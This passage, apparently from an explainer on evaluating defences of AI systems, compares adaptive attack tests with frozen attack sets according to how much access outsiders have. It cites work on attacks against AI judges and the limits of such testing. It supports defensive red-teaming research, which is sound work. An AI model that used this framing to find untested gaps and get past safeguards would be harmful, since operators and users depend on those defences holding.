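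The choice of test depends on what access the operator gives outsiders. If anyone can open a chat and try again, the adaptive test is the better guide, even when the operator keeps the model's name secret. If outsiders can only submit documents and never see the output, a frozen test with a large, recent set of attacks better matches the real threat. The operator should still allow for some learning, since an attacker who submits many documents may eventually notice which ones had an effect.

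Researchers can help by stating which attackers their results don't cover. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of attacks on AI judges, says that it did not test attackers who knew the defence or who adapted their messages to the replies. Even adaptive tests are limited because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, an experiment can show that a defence fails but can't prove that no attack will succeed.
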